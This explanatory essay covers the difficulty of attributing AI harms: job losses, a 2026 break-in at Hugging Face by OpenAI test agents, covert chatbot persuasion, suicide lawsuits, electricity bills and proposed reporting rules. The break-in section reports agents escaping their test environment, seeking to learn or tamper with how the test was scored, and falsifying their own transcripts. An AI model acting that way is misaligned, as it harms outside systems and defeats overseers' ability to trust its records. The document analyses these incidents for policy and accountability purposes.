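Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reports for NPR that many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work, while economists are less sure. The graduates may be right, but a government that wanted to help them would need to know whether to address AI, remote work or gaps in their education.

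### Whether a larger shock would be easier to trace

Perhaps the argument over AI and employment has lasted this long only because the effect is small. The pandemic moved the relative employment of young people in exposed occupations by about 13 percentage points. If AI halved employment in those occupations within a year, neither interest rates nor remote work would be a believable explanation. Mass layoffs would also show up in unemployment insurance claims much sooner than a drop in hiring shows up in payroll records. When restaurants laid off their staff in the spring of 2020, the cause was clear without a statistical model. The same would probably be true of a sudden and very large loss of jobs to AI, or of a very large rise in fraud.

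The payroll study's method could nonetheless work worse in such a case, because it needs occupations that AI has barely touched. Suppose AI eliminates 40% of the jobs in exposed occupations and 30% of the jobs in the others. For every 100 jobs each group had at the start, the exposed occupations now have 60 and the others have 70, a gap of 14%. That is smaller than today's 19%, although the harm is far greater. The fall in total employment would be obvious, but economists would have no good comparison group for separating AI's effect from that of an ordinary recession.

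Measures of exposure would also go out of date faster during a takeoff. The main measure in the payroll study rates how well language models could do each task, so it would misclassify many occupations if AI learned to control robots. Researchers could rate the tasks again, but they would have to decide when each occupation became exposed, and the ratings might change every few months.

The restaurant closures of 2020 were easy to explain partly because they followed public orders on a known date. A collapse in employment during a takeoff might coincide with a fall in the stock market or a halt in data centre construction. Workers could then lose their jobs because AI had replaced them or because AI companies had run out of money. Both kinds of job loss would be effects of AI, but the first might need new kinds of income support and the second an ordinary economic stimulus.

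A shock large enough to be unmistakable might also come too late to help anyone during the takeoff. Employers tend to cut hiring before they lay people off, and they take time to reorganise around AI. An 18-month takeoff that began in January 2027 would end in the middle of 2028. If Procter & Gamble spreads its planned job cuts evenly until the end of 2030, it would not yet have made most of them by then.

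## Incidents, lawsuits and reporting rules

Economists have argued for more than a year over whether AI has reduced employment among young people, but investigators took only ten days to establish that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A change in someone's opinions or state of mind is also harder to trace than a break-in, because it leaves at most a record of what the person read, while a break-in leaves logs.

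### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of the agents escaped from the isolated test environment.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system did it, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
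| 20 July | The two companies find evidence that they are investigating the same intruder |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | METR publishes a study of the agents' reasoning |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, which took hours instead of days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They tried commercial models first, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a freely available model, which they ran on their own computers.

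The log showed that an AI system was responsible but not which company had built it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff made the connection while investigating the alert of 19 July. They found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored online and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials because of the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face hadn't managed to analyse its log.

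OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. Its staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the tests continue. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected system offline, fixed some of its weaknesses and resumed testing two days later.

Finding out why the agents had done it took longer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared with one another and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's report describes them as looking for the answers. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents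 that wanted to tamper with the scoring.

The agents had also learned to falsify their own transcripts. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsification was small in scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More capable systems might falsify more of the record, so logs could become less trustworthy during a takeoff.

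The ten-day figure comes from a case in which the victim noticed the attack. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a suit that four nonprofits brought against five AI companies, lists incidents that the press reported in September and October, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Olson writes in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm. An attribution delay can be calculated only for a break-in that someone has noticed, so the known cases probably make such incidents look easier to trace than they are.

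### What California has to prove

OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so California's suit is about whether the company is legally responsible. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws.

To prove a public nuisance, California generally has to show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered everyone who relies on the internet by testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The unfair competition claim is partly about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models securely. For that part, California has to show that the assurances were likely to mislead people, but not that any customer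 lost money by believing them.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. California could therefore win without calculating how much damage the agents did.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because a break-in at one company isn't obviously an injury to the public. To show a continuing danger, Bonta cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be fair, but it could also help California, since OpenAI should have been able to foresee a problem the whole industry knew about.

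OpenAI holds most of the evidence. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told the company in August to keep everything related to the break-in. California says OpenAI has since answered its subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even when a harm leaves detailed logs, outsiders may need a court order to read them.

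### Persuasion that few people notice

A chatbot that gradually changes people's political views also leaves a record of every word, but the record doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect with an experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For four weeks, registered voters from three American states used a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions.

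For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant.

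The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Brief mentions also seem to persuade people very little. Participants whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot the most chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest chances, but their views didn't change any more.

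Only an experiment could have revealed an effect this small. Polls often move by more than a point for other reasons. In this case the average might hardly have moved, because the chatbot pushed supporters of the payment one way and opponents the other. Comparing people who discuss the economy with chatbots to those who don't would also be misleading, since the two groups probably already had different views. Researchers couldn't have relied on users to notice either, because those in the covert group were only slightly more likely than others to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

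Even this experiment was too small to measure a one-point shift well. For an 80% chance of detecting one, the researchers would have needed about 37,000 people to complete the final survey, but only 2,566 did.

People who fear covert manipulation because of earlier studies are probably blaming AI for too much, since most of those studies paid participants to have the kind of open conversation that moved views by 21 points in this study. But a company that secretly shifted votes by one point, which can decide a close election, would probably escape blame.

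Detecting what such a company was doing would be easier than measuring its effect on voters. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. More forceful persuasion would be easier to spot, since participants readily recognised what the open chatbot was doing. A determined company might still be more persuasive than the experiment suggests, because the researchers kept their instructions restrained and didn't train the models to persuade.

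### Chatbots and suicide

Families in the United States are suing OpenAI over suicides they believe ChatGPT helped cause. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of 33 coordinated suits, in which a father says the chatbot's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to take his own life. A chat log can record what the chatbot told someone in a crisis, but not what the person would have done without it.

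In a California negligence case over a suicide linked to a chatbot, the family generally has to show that the company's carelessness was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the death would have happened anyway. The family must also connect the death to something the company did wrong, such as leaving out a safeguard, because the carelessness made no difference if a carefully designed chatbot would have had the same effect. The company may also argue that the suicide was the person's own decision, and a court would then consider whether the company could have foreseen it.

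Many people who die by suicide were already ill, so the company can blame another cause. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could argue that the illness caused the attempt. But the illness may also have made him more vulnerable to the chatbot, in which case the attempt might not have happened without both.

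Even if researchers had good statistics, they might not settle such cases. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide each year, and that 2 of the 3 would have died without it. The chatbot caused a third of the deaths, but no family could show from this evidence alone that it was more likely than not the cause of their relative's death. If only 1 of the 3 would have died without it, every family could show this, including the third whose relatives would have died anyway. Chat logs and medical records may help a court work out which deaths the chatbot caused, but rarely with certainty.

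The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths that chatbots cause. If 100 million Americans use a chatbot and die by suicide at about the national rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, there will be about 14,000 suicides a year among them even if the chatbot has no effect. Some of the families will find troubling conversations and may wrongly blame the chatbot. Families who never see the conversations won't suspect a chatbot that did contribute. Lawsuits also don't count the people a chatbot talks out of suicide.

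Many lawsuits also end before a court decides what caused the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, making many of the same claims that Meta had recently settled over its social media products. A settlement can pay victims and change a company's behaviour without establishing how much harm its product did.

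### Electricity bills

Many Americans blame data centres for their rising electricity bills. A new data centre can push other customers' bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and needs no new equipment, the grid charge falls to 8 cents, because the same cost is spread over more electricity. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on equipment for the data centre and divides that cost among all customers, the charge rises to 12 cents.

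Researchers have found evidence of both effects. In 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity demand had grown faster since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. The same year, the independent monitor of PJM, an electricity market that covers all or part of 13 states, estimated that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for a single year. The monitor could recalculate PJM's auction results without the data centres, but economists who study jobs have no comparable way to work out what would have happened without AI.

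Both results can be right, because the first covers the whole country through 2024 and the second covers one region's capacity costs for the following year. Blaming data centres for higher bills would therefore have been wrong in many states a few years ago but partly right in PJM's region more recently. AI accounts for only part of the data centres' share, because they also run ordinary internet services.

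Voters opposed data centres before economists had agreed on whether they raise electricity bills. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centres went against development, according to J.P. Morgan figures cited in Cameron (2026), *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. People also worried about water use and jobs, so the votes don't show how many of them blamed data centres for their bills. Where the grid had spare capacity, blocking a data centre may have left bills higher than if it had been built. A household in PJM's region may also be unknowingly paying extra because of data centres in another state.

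### Auditors and incident reports

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, lists measures that could shorten the attribution delay. The group wants governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies. It also wants the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Some companies already publish a few such figures. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

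Auditors and indicators would help investigators identify which AI systems could have caused a harm. If a new kind of software flaw started to appear in March, an auditor could check which unreleased models had been writing code in February. This wouldn't help much with suicides or lost jobs, where people usually know which AI system to suspect but struggle to estimate what would have happened without it.

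So far, companies have let outside auditors in voluntarily. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR reported that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the redactions marked in the text. METR's staff also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledged that this pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

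The main objection to such access is that auditors might leak valuable secrets, like those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A leak could help other companies speed up too, and so shorten the takeoff that the audit was meant to make safer.

Chan and colleagues also suggest compulsory incident reporting, which would help with the earlier step of recording that a harm has happened. If three companies each had one puzzling incident, a regulator that received all three reports might see a pattern that no company could see alone. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But its provision on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified.

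Companies may report less if their reports are likely to be used against them. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the 80 losses of control. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. American pilots now get some protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. Similar protection for AI companies would probably lead to more reports, but it could also weaken suits like California's.

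### Layoff disclosure

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation contributed. In November 2025, two US senators proposed a national law on reporting AI-related job losses. Such rules would help record these losses, since existing layoff counts rely on what employers choose to announce.

The main objection is that employers would still be reporting their own motives, as they do in those counts. Layoff disclosures would also miss the drop in hiring that the payroll records show. A more useful rule might require large employers to report when they began using AI and for which jobs. This would give economists better data for comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't.

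### Limits on the pace of progress

The group has also proposed a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities, which would lengthen the takeoff rather than shorten the attribution delay. In the earlier example of an 18-month takeoff, cutting the delay from 24 months to 12 would let people trace harms from the first third of the takeoff before it ends. Lengthening the takeoff to 36 months and leaving the delay at 24 would also let them trace harms from the first third, and doing both would let them trace harms from the first two thirds.

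Like the pauses Ord suggests, a speed limit would help most with the steps that better reporting can't shorten, such as waiting for slow harms to appear.

No government had imposed a general limit of this kind by late 2026. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the break-in. However, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. The main objection to a compulsory limit is that a country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend international agreements and tools to check compliance.

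Such checks would be difficult with current measurements. If the law capped companies at 1.5 times their previous speed, a regulator with only METR's published estimates for Anthropic, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken it.
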